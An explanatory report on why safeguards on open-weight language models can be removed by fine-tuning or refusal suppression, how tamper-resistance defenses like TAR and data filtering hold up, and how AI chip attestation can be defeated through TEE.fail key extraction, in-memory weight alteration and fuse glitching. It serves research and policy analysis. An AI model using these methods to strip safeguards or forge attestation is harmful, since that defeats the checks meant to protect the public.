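A language model consists mainly of its weights, which are billions of numbers, and a program that uses them to predict the next piece of text. The weights hold everything the model has learned, including facts about biology and the tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Developers usually add the refusals late in training, using examples in which the right response to a harmful request is to decline.

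A company that runs a model on its own servers can also filter its inputs and outputs and close the accounts of people who misuse it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a paper on testing open models without their safeguards, explains that such controls don't work for open weights, because users have direct access to the model. A developer can supply a filter with the model, but users can switch it off, so any safeguard meant to last has to be in the weights.

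Weights are easy to change. Further training, called fine-tuning, starts from the released weights and adjusts them to fit new examples. At each step, a program calculates a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the desired output. It then changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

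(The gradient measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly.) The developer trained the model to refuse in much the same way, and someone with different examples can train it to stop refusing.

Removing the safeguards from a released model usually takes little work because refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a few steps of fine-tuning can be enough.

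*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how widely this holds by trying nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which already had special defenses. It scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where a high score means specific and convincing help. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. Under the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to alter.

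Two of the nine methods used only harmless training data, and these also made models more likely to give harmful answers. A company that adapts an open model to its own business can therefore weaken the safeguards by accident.

### Training a model to resist more training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make a safeguard survive fine-tuning. Their method, TAR, first trains the model to give useless output on a dangerous subject and then rehearses attacks. In each round, a program fine-tunes the model as an attacker would and measures how much of the dangerous knowledge comes back. It then adjusts the original weights so that such an attack would achieve less. In words, the training minimizes

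λ₁ × (danger after a simulated attack) + λ₂ × (damage to harmless abilities),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts.

The team tested TAR on a model with 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public benchmark. The questions cover expert background knowledge, as a stand-in for knowledge that would be directly useful for weapons or cyberattacks. Each question has four answers, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

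| Subject | Correct answers without a defense | With TAR, before an attack | With TAR, average after 24 to 26 kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

These results were much better than those of earlier methods. After the same attacks, a model protected by the best-known alternative, RMU, answered 64.9% of the biosecurity questions correctly. But TAR lowered the model's accuracy on questions about other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It also did little to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful requests still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary model.

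The averaged results made TAR look more robust than it was. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on it five times each, changing only the random choices made during training. For all three attacks, the best run raised biosecurity accuracy above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. An attacker can keep only the best result, just as someone attacking an Xbox One needs only one success in thousands of restarts. A second defense, RepNoise, failed in the same way.

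Qi and colleagues also found that TAR had damaged the model more than the original tests suggested. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

Attackers may not need to fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM, a "self-destructing" defense that makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. They used two known methods of suppressing refusals that involve no further training, so SEAM's penalty never took effect. On one set of harmful requests, the stronger method raised the success rate from 2% to 73% for SEAM, from 5% to 26% for TAR, and from 13% to 85% for the same model without either defense.

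TAR clearly held up better than SEAM there, though on another set of requests the attack's success rate against TAR reached 62%. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked, which is reasonable when an attacker can retry in private. Their added defense reduced success rates by only 10 to 20%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that testing resistance to fine-tuning is not enough, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate it without changing its weights.

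### Leaving the knowledge out

Suppressing a model's refusals won't reveal information the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore filtered the training text before training. They listed terms common in papers on dangerous biology and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The stricter filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. In a gentler version, used for the last part of training, a small language model checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless.

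The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (often words or parts of words). Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, and no better than chance on one version of the biosecurity test. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier defenses had usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the filtered knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the strongest earlier defenses.

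Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information. The filtered models answered well when given a summary of a relevant paper along with the question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or willing to help with a crime, whereas scientific facts come from a small number of documents that a filter can find.

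### Is the resistance real?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues removed most of the filtered model's advantage in resisting fine-tuning by rewriting the weights of O'Brien's models without changing any of their answers (*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, October 2026). Many different sets of weights give exactly the same answers, but some learn faster than others. After 293 steps of fine-tuning, the rewritten filtered model answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model without the rewriting. The team could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. They concluded that the resistance O'Brien's team had measured came from the way the weights happened to be written.

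That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The attack was much shorter than O'Brien's and was run three times for each setting. On questions held back from training, the rewritten filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, so some advantage may remain. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can slow an attack, but they rule out a guarantee based only on how much information the released model contains.

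A model with a single weight, a, shows why. The model multiplies its input x, which is either 1 or −1, by a, and the right answer is x itself. If a = 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the right answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One step of size 1 therefore gives

a = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1,

and the model is now always right. It contained no information about the answer, but it was one step away from learning it.

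Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that process proteins instead of text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. These models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on others, and the gap on viral proteins grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost ability and cost $47 to $79 in computing for the largest model.

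The strongest new defense of 2026 combines filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on some of the removed documents, adding the gradient instead of subtracting it, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

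| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone (tokens) | Filtering and suppression (tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The trend is promising because the models people worry about are much larger than these. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the largest model in the table. Suppression also somewhat damaged the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine. Rosati's objection may apply here too, since a token count describes only the attack the researchers tried.

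### How much does it cost to undo a safeguard?

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens they used are about 0.06% of the model's original training text. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs $50. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost at about $200. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

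These figures exclude the cost of finding suitable training data. O'Brien and colleagues think this could become the main obstacle, since creating WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. The best argument for filtering is that an attacker has to put back what the developer left out. That argument is weaker when the missing documents are public and only need collecting.

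The essay argues that falling computing costs limit what any safeguard can achieve. Nobody would pay more to remove a safeguard than to train a similar model without one, and training gets cheaper every year. If an attacker has a budget of B and costs fall by a factor of r each year, a safeguard must cost at least B × rᵗ to remove today to withstand that attacker for t years.

| Assumed fall in costs | Cost today needed to stay above $10,000 for three years |
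|---|---|
| 1.4 times a year (better hardware only) | $10,000 × 1.4³ ≈ $27,000 |
| 4.2 times a year (better hardware and training methods) | $10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $741,000 |

Even the lower figure is more than 100 times the essay's estimate for O'Brien's models. AI agents that can do the engineering may also reduce the skill an attacker needs. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* therefore treats safeguards as a way to gain time for other defenses. It concludes that safeguards must become much stronger, or the difficulty of removing them must grow faster than models do.

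When the essay appeared, its author knew of no published measurements of that growth, but Maiwald and colleagues have since published some. The cost of restoring the lost language-modeling ability rose three- to sixfold between their 650-million-parameter and 3-billion-parameter models, a 4.6-fold increase in size. If cost stayed proportional to size, undoing the filter in a trillion-parameter model would cost roughly $16,000 to $26,000. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the sizes tested and to a different kind of model, but it suggests that the cost would be more likely to stop a hobbyist than a well-funded group.

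### How far does the comparison with consoles go?

Researchers have compared open-weight safeguards with hardware other than consoles and phones. Qi and colleagues mention the ratings for burglar-resistant safes, where TL-15 means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The essay imagines giving someone a clock and a toolkit and trying to make sure that they can never set the clock to a certain number. The comparison with consoles and phones below is an inference from the evidence on each, not a finding of this research.

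| Question | Console or phone | Open-weight model on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| What checks for changes? | The boot ROM and each later stage | Nothing in the weights |
| What does an attacker need? | A flaw, a glitch or a signing key | The published weights, and often some training data |
| Can other people reuse the result? | Usually only by repeating the attack on each device | Yes, by copying the altered file |
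| Does the user still need the maker? | For online play, the store and updates | No |
| What can stay protected? | Secrets held by a separate processor | Only what the model never learned |

The most important difference is that a file of weights cannot reject changes, and no improvement in training would let it. The first Switch would have rejected unsigned programs sent over USB if its boot ROM had been correct. A developer can sign the weights so that careful users can confirm they have the original, but people who want an altered version can ignore the signature.

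The problem is worse because altered models can be copied. An altered model is more like the PS3's modified system software, which one expert could prepare for many people to install, than like a tethered exploit such as checkm8. If one person spends $80 to remove a safeguard and shares the result, everyone else can download it without spending that money again.

Most of the remedies that helped console and phone makers have no counterpart for released AI models. Sony's new keys worked because updated PS3s still checked signatures. Apple could protect data on the iPhone X because the Secure Enclave was still intact, but a model's refusals and knowledge are in the same file, which the user controls completely. Developers could encrypt the weights and let only certain chips run them, but the model would no longer be open in the same sense. Nintendo can ban an altered Switch from its servers,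 while a model on someone's own computer doesn't need a server. A court could order one person to stop distributing an altered model, but as with the PS3 keys, the order wouldn't retrieve existing copies.

The closest counterpart to a hardware revision is a safer next version of the model. It doesn't change the copies people already have, and some users may prefer the old version, just as some buyers look for "unpatched" Switches. Many others will move to the new model because it is more capable. But while Nintendo's revision made new consoles harder to hack, a new model with ordinary refusal training is no harder to alter than the old one. It may also be more dangerous once altered, because it is more capable.

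The developer's best opportunity to fix weaknesses therefore comes before release, as it does for a chipmaker with a boot ROM. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says its authors knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which anyone had reported pre-release testing with fine-tuning attacks.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data resembles keeping a secret out of the chip, as Sony did with its signing keys. Hackers still calculated those keys from Sony's signatures, and a capable model may similarly be able to work out some missing facts from related ones. Unlike Sony's keys, much of what a filter removes is still in libraries and on the web, and users can give it to the model.

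### What is a removable safeguard worth?

A safeguard can be useful even if a determined expert can remove it, just as a safe that resists a break-in for 15 minutes is useful if the police arrive in ten. Qi and colleagues accept that a defense may make attacks harder on average without stopping the strongest attackers, and they ask developers to say exactly which attacks it withstands.

The extra work needed to undo filtering protects less if attackers share their results. Many people have harmless reasons to want a model that refuses less, so someone is likely to publish one. Far fewer have a reason to restore detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, and those who do may keep the result to themselves. Each attacker would then have to find the data and do the training separately, which gives filtering an advantage over refusals beyond the difference in computing needed to undo them.

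Safeguards can also prevent accidents. Hossain and colleagues found that every defense they tested failed against a full-strength attack. But when they limited the attack to 64 training steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, a defense called Booster cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. A business that fine-tunes a model on poorly checked data could benefit from such protection. O'Brien's filtered models did better still, since harmless fine-tuning restored none of the missing knowledge.

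Filtering can deprive legitimate users of useful information, because the same facts may help a doctor and a bioweapons maker. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that such knowledge is hard to filter well, but still considers filtering the safer option while later safeguards remain weak. It suggests that companies that keep their weights private could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a complete one. The developer of an open-weight model can't separate users this way, because everyone gets the same file.

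Open release also has benefits that a closed model can't fully match. People can adapt an open model to their own needs and keep their data on their own computers, and researchers can study how it works. Qi's team could show that TAR was weaker than reported, and Rosati's team could challenge the results on filtering, because the original researchers had published their models. A developer should expect someone to remove an open model's refusals, so before release it has to weigh these benefits against what the model could do without them.

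## What if AI protections depend on keys burned into chips?

Unlike a file of weights, which can't reject changes, a chip can reject unsigned software and hold a secret that its owner can't easily read. Developers and governments therefore hope to use AI chips to keep weights secret, learn what a remote machine is running and enforce rules about where people may use the chips. Most of these plans rely on a private key that the factory burns into each chip's fuses. If someone extracts that key, no update can make it secret again.

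### Encrypted weights, attestation and chip rules

A developer can encrypt a model's weights and keep the decryption key on its own server. The server sends the key only to machines with an approved chip and approved software, over a connection that ends inside the machine's protected memory. The machine's operator can then run the model but can't copy or fine-tune it, so the model would keep its trained refusals, which anyone can remove from an open-weight model.

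Attestation gives the developer evidence about a machine it can't see. The chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running. In confidential computing, attestation comes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the operating system and from the company that runs the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's Blackwell chips, together with a suitable processor, protect weights, prompts and answers in memory and on the links between chips.

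Governments could use the same keys to enforce rules. A location check would require a chip to prove roughly where it is, and a usage limit would slow or stop the chip outside agreed conditions. So far, companies have mainly used such limits for commercial purposes. Nvidia, for example, uses fuses to switch off parts of some chips and sells those chips as different products.

### From a fused key to a signed report

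*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains how this works on the H100, a widely used Nvidia accelerator. At the factory, Nvidia gives each chip its own elliptic-curve key pair. It burns the private key, called the identity key, into the chip's fuses and destroys all other copies. It keeps the public key and signs a certificate for it. Unlike a PS3, which only checks signatures, an H100 has to make them, so it must contain its private key, which an attacker with the right equipment might be able to read.

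At every full reset, the GPU computes a second key pair, the attestation key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of Nvidia's design, found that the GPU does this by combining the fused secret with measurements of the firmware. Altered firmware should therefore produce a different key, much as altered sepOS does on an iPhone. The identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key.

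A remote party, called the verifier, requests a report by sending the GPU a fresh random number of at least 128 bits. (Nvidia calls this a nonce, but unlike an ECDSA nonce it doesn't have to be secret.) The GPU returns a report that contains this number and the firmware measurements, signed with the attestation key. The verifier can check the report itself or send it to a service that Nvidia runs.

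| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Five certificates connect the attestation key, through the identity key, to Nvidia's root certificate | A chip that Nvidia didn't make |
| Nvidia has not revoked any of the certificates | A chip that Nvidia no longer trusts |
| The signature is valid and the random number is the right one | An altered report, or an old one that someone recorded |
| The measurements match the values Nvidia lists for this GPU and driver | The wrong firmware |

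If every check succeeds, the verifier knows which chip produced the report and what firmware it had loaded. The report doesn't show which building the chip is in or what happens in its memory afterward.

The GPU's report also covers only part of the machine. The main processor, usually from Intel or AMD, has its own attestation key and signs a separate report on the protected virtual machine, so a verifier has to trust both chips.

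### Three attacks on the processor's half

In fall 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on the processors' protections. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory that lets the attacker observe or interfere with the traffic.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Access to data in Intel's protected memory, and a way around AMD's attestation |
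| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | An attestation key from Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Keys from Intel's and AMD's current TEEs, including attestation keys |

TEE.fail matters most for AI because new servers use DDR5 memory. CyberInsider reported that researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix built the equipment partly from secondhand components. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), they said some of the attestation keys came from "fully updated machines in trusted status", so installing every update had not protected those machines.

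The weakness is that Intel and AMD processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address into the same block. An observer can't decrypt the block but can see when it recurs, and these patterns can reveal what a program is calculating.

ECDSA signatures are especially vulnerable to such leaks. An observer who learns the nonce behind a single signature can calculate the signing key with the same arithmetic that exposed Sony's keys. Even a new, perfectly random nonce is enough if it leaks while the processor is using it. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, an attack called HyperTheft demonstrated in 2024 that model weights can leak through similar patterns.

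The TEE.fail team could use the extracted keys to sign a report describing a protected virtual machine that didn't exist. It then ran AI programs on GPUs without any TEE and still passed Nvidia's attestation. The keys came from the CPUs, and the team didn't need to read the fuses in an Nvidia GPU. A developer that sent its decryption key to such a machine would have given away its model's weights.

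According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack also requires control of the operating system's kernel and takes about three minutes. Both conditions would be difficult for a burglar in a data center to meet, but the company that owns the server already controls its kernel and can open the case at any time. A TEE is supposed to keep secrets from that company too.

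SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. Both companies consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope for their products. Nvidia had set a more ambitious goal for the H100. Nertney wrote that interposers on memory and on the link to the GPU should not be able to leak data, and excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks. But Nvidia could not meet that goal alone, because it relied on Intel and AMD to protect the processor's memory.

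### Changing the weights after the check

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium showed that an attacker can alter a model without touching any key. Lyngaas (2026) reported the work for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. Nvidia was a partner in the work, according to Eclypsium's own account, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026).

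Eclypsium changed model weights in a running machine's memory. One altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. According to a Taiwanese news report, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), such an attack takes less than a minute and users wouldn't notice it. Two independent hardware experts endorsed the findings.

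A model's weights are verified when they are loaded. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that an attacker's program with high privileges on the machine can change them afterward. Similarly, a boot ROM's check of the next program doesn't prevent later changes to that program.

Nvidia replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block them. Those protections help only if the operator uses them, and an H100 can run with confidential computing switched off, which leaves that feature's barriers and encryption inactive.

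Attackers may also be able to change memory through the GPU. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighboring rows flip. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes two teams using it on Nvidia cards from the generation before the H100 to take complete control of the computer. The attacks worked only with the IOMMU off, which is a common default. The IOMMU limits what memory a device can reach, as the DART does on an iPhone.

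Nvidia had recommended error-correcting memory as the defense against Rowhammer. In September, Amir (2026) reported in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* that a newer attack, GPUThor, undermines that advice. Owners can at least switch on the IOMMU on machines they already have.

### Fuses that removed a limit

The most direct evidence about usage limits comes from Nvidia's CMP 170HX, a card for mining cryptocurrency. It contains the same silicon as the A100, a leading AI accelerator released in 2020, but fuses disable much of it. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, November 2026) reports a fault-injection attack that lets the owner burn any fuse on the chip.

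| | Mining card as sold | Mining card after the attack | A100 as sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 8 GB | 80 GB on nine of ten cards, 64 GB on the other | 80 GB |
| Active processing blocks | 70 | About 120 to 126 | 108 |
| Speed in one test (trillion operations per second) | – | 85.9 | 72.5 |

The altered card was 18% faster than a real A100 in that test because Nvidia switches off some working blocks on every A100 it sells. A headline in Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack* gives prices of $2,500 for the mining card and $20,000 for an A100.

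Other hackers had already removed part of the limit. In a September talk, *FACEB13D exploit*, Krohn (2026) described unlocking 64 GB of memory and the card's full computing performance. Fault injection unlocked the rest, but it needs physical access and must be tuned to each chip. Finding working settings takes one to 48 hours, according to Antipov (2026) in *Один провал напряжения против заводской защиты NVIDIA*, and wrong settings can damage the card.

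Kate blames both the glitch and the decision to let burning some of this chip's fuses remove restrictions. Because burning a fuse is permanent, it should only ever add restrictions. Following this rule would leave an attacker with fewer useful fuses to burn, though a glitch could still make the chip misread its fuses.

This work doesn't show that anyone can read an H100's identity key. The A100 predates Nvidia's confidential computing, and Nvidia built this limit to separate its products, not to keep chips from a hostile government. But a government that allowed only a slower version of a chip to be exported would rely on the same kind of limit. The buyer would own the chip, have as much time as needed and gain a great deal from removing the limit.

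### The Chip Security Act

The proposed US Chip Security Act, which representatives introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. According to Legis1, a site that tracks legislation, the department would have 180 days to put this in place. An amended text from August 2025 allowed one year (US House of Representatives, 2025).

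The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026. Legis1 records a vote of 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. On July 15, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to include the bill, which was still a proposal, in the annual defense act.

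The Chip Security Act wouldn't necessarily require a new circuit. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted regular inspections at the buyer's site, or certificates from a US company that controlled the chips, instead of an electronic check. Nvidia opposes backdoors, kill switches and spyware in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, responds that the text can't be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside permitted areas. The bill would therefore let the government locate chips without disabling them.

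One electronic method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives after a time t, the chip can be no farther away than

distance = speed of light × t/2.

A chip that answers after 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. It is probably much closer, because real networks are slower than light in empty space. The chip's owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer.

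The calculation is valid only if the right chip is answering, which the server checks by verifying a signature made with the chip's key. If the owner has extracted that key, an ordinary computer near the server can sign the answers while the chip runs on another continent.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that can help customers track where their GPUs are. This could help an honest company notice missing equipment, but a smuggler wouldn't install it.

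### If one generation of chips broke

Suppose a company has sold 500,000 accelerators of one model, and a laboratory learns to extract the private key from any unit it owns, at $10,000 per unit. (These figures are invented.) The damage depends heavily on whether the units share a key.

If all 500,000 chips share a key, the laboratory can pay $10,000 once to extract it and then sign reports for any of them, or for chips that don't exist. A verifier can't tell these reports from real ones, just as a PS3 couldn't recognize a forged signature. The verifier could block the forgeries only by rejecting the key, which would also block reports from every honest owner.

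If each chip has a unique key, as the H100 does, the laboratory can impersonate only the chip it opened. Nvidia can revoke that chip's certificate without affecting the other 499,999. But someone first has to find out which chip was opened, and the forged reports pass every check. A verifier might notice one chip apparently working in two places, or doing more work than one chip could.

| | Same key in every unit | Different key in each unit |
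|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can forge after opening one chip | Reports for every unit | Reports for that unit |
| What the maker can revoke | All units or none | One unit, or the whole model |
| Who loses access if the maker revokes the stolen key | Every owner | The owner of that unit |
| Weights already sent to a forged machine | Lost | Lost |
| What a verifier can still refuse | Every unit of the model | Any unit it distrusts, including the whole model |

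Unique keys do little to protect weights, because one leak is enough to expose them. If a developer sends its weights to 1,000 machines, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being run by a thief, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With ten machines, it's about 1%. Revoking a certificate afterward protects the developer's next model but doesn't recover the stolen one. The developer's best defense is to send the weights to only a few carefully chosen places.

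Large models complicate this because they run on many chips at once. In the 2025 talk *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, Egan said that efficient attestation, key management and secure links between accelerators still needed work.

Unique keys help more against smuggling, but how much depends on the cost of extracting each one. A smuggler with 1,000 chips would have to extract 1,000 keys to make all of them appear to be in permitted places. At $10,000 per key, this would cost $10 million, a third of the chips' value if each is worth $30,000. If better equipment reduced the cost to $100 per key, the total would be only $100,000, and the location check would hardly matter.

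A boot ROM bug like the one Katze found in the Tegra X2 could make an attack very easy to repeat on other chips. On an accelerator, it might let any owner sign false reports without a laboratory, even if each chip had its own key. Nvidia's chain of five certificates includes one for the GPU model, so a verifier could reject every GPU of that model and continue to trust corrected chips. Honest owners of the older GPUs would lose access to encrypted weights, but their hardware would still run everything else.

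A verifier can refuse a chip only if it is in contact with the chip and has current information. Nertney warns that sites without a network connection, which have to check reports locally, may be using an old list of revoked certificates. A usage limit that the chip enforces by itself is weaker still because no verifier is involved, so Kate's card can use its 80 GB without Nvidia's approval.

A chip could instead need a new license from its maker every month. The maker would sign each license with a key that never leaves the company, so nobody could forge a license by opening the chip. But a boot ROM bug might let the owner skip the license check, just as one let owners of the first Switch skip Nintendo's signature check.

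### Data centers and living rooms

Nintendo couldn't visit everyone who owned a vulnerable Switch. AI accelerators are fewer and far more expensive, so a maker can record who bought each one, and an inspector can check whether the buyer still has it. Most are in locked buildings with cameras and a limited staff. An opened server with an extra board under its memory is easier to find than a wire in someone's pocket, which a guard might overlook.

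The high price also makes accelerators harder to replace. Replacing 500,000 of them at $30,000 each would cost $15 billion, so a maker would probably replace only those in the most sensitive places.

Supply problems can weaken the protections too. During a shortage of one security chip, Nvidia offered versions of the A100 and five other cards without it, according to its *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*. These versions kept the root of trust inside the GPU and had their own part numbers. A rule requiring the extra chip would have forced Nvidia to stop selling those cards until supplies recovered.

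Guards and cameras protect a server from outsiders but not from its operator, who controls them. A large cloud company has a strong reason not to steal a customer's weights, because doing so would risk its business. A state that had obtained chips illegally would not have that worry. It could keep them for years, employ specialists and destroy dozens of units while learning how to read one. Gaasedelen needed only about two years to break the well-defended Xbox One.

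People with that much time may already have restricted chips. On November 12, 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published an analysis of released AI models by Unemployment Labs. According to Antipov (2026), in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, the analysis found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. US rules restrict the sale of these chips to China. The finding is an inference from the models' files, and even if it's right, the companies could have rented the chips in another country.

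This kind of analysis doesn't rely on the chip, so extracting a key wouldn't defeat it. But it works only on models whose developers release the weights, and a developer that knew about the test could try to remove the traces before release.
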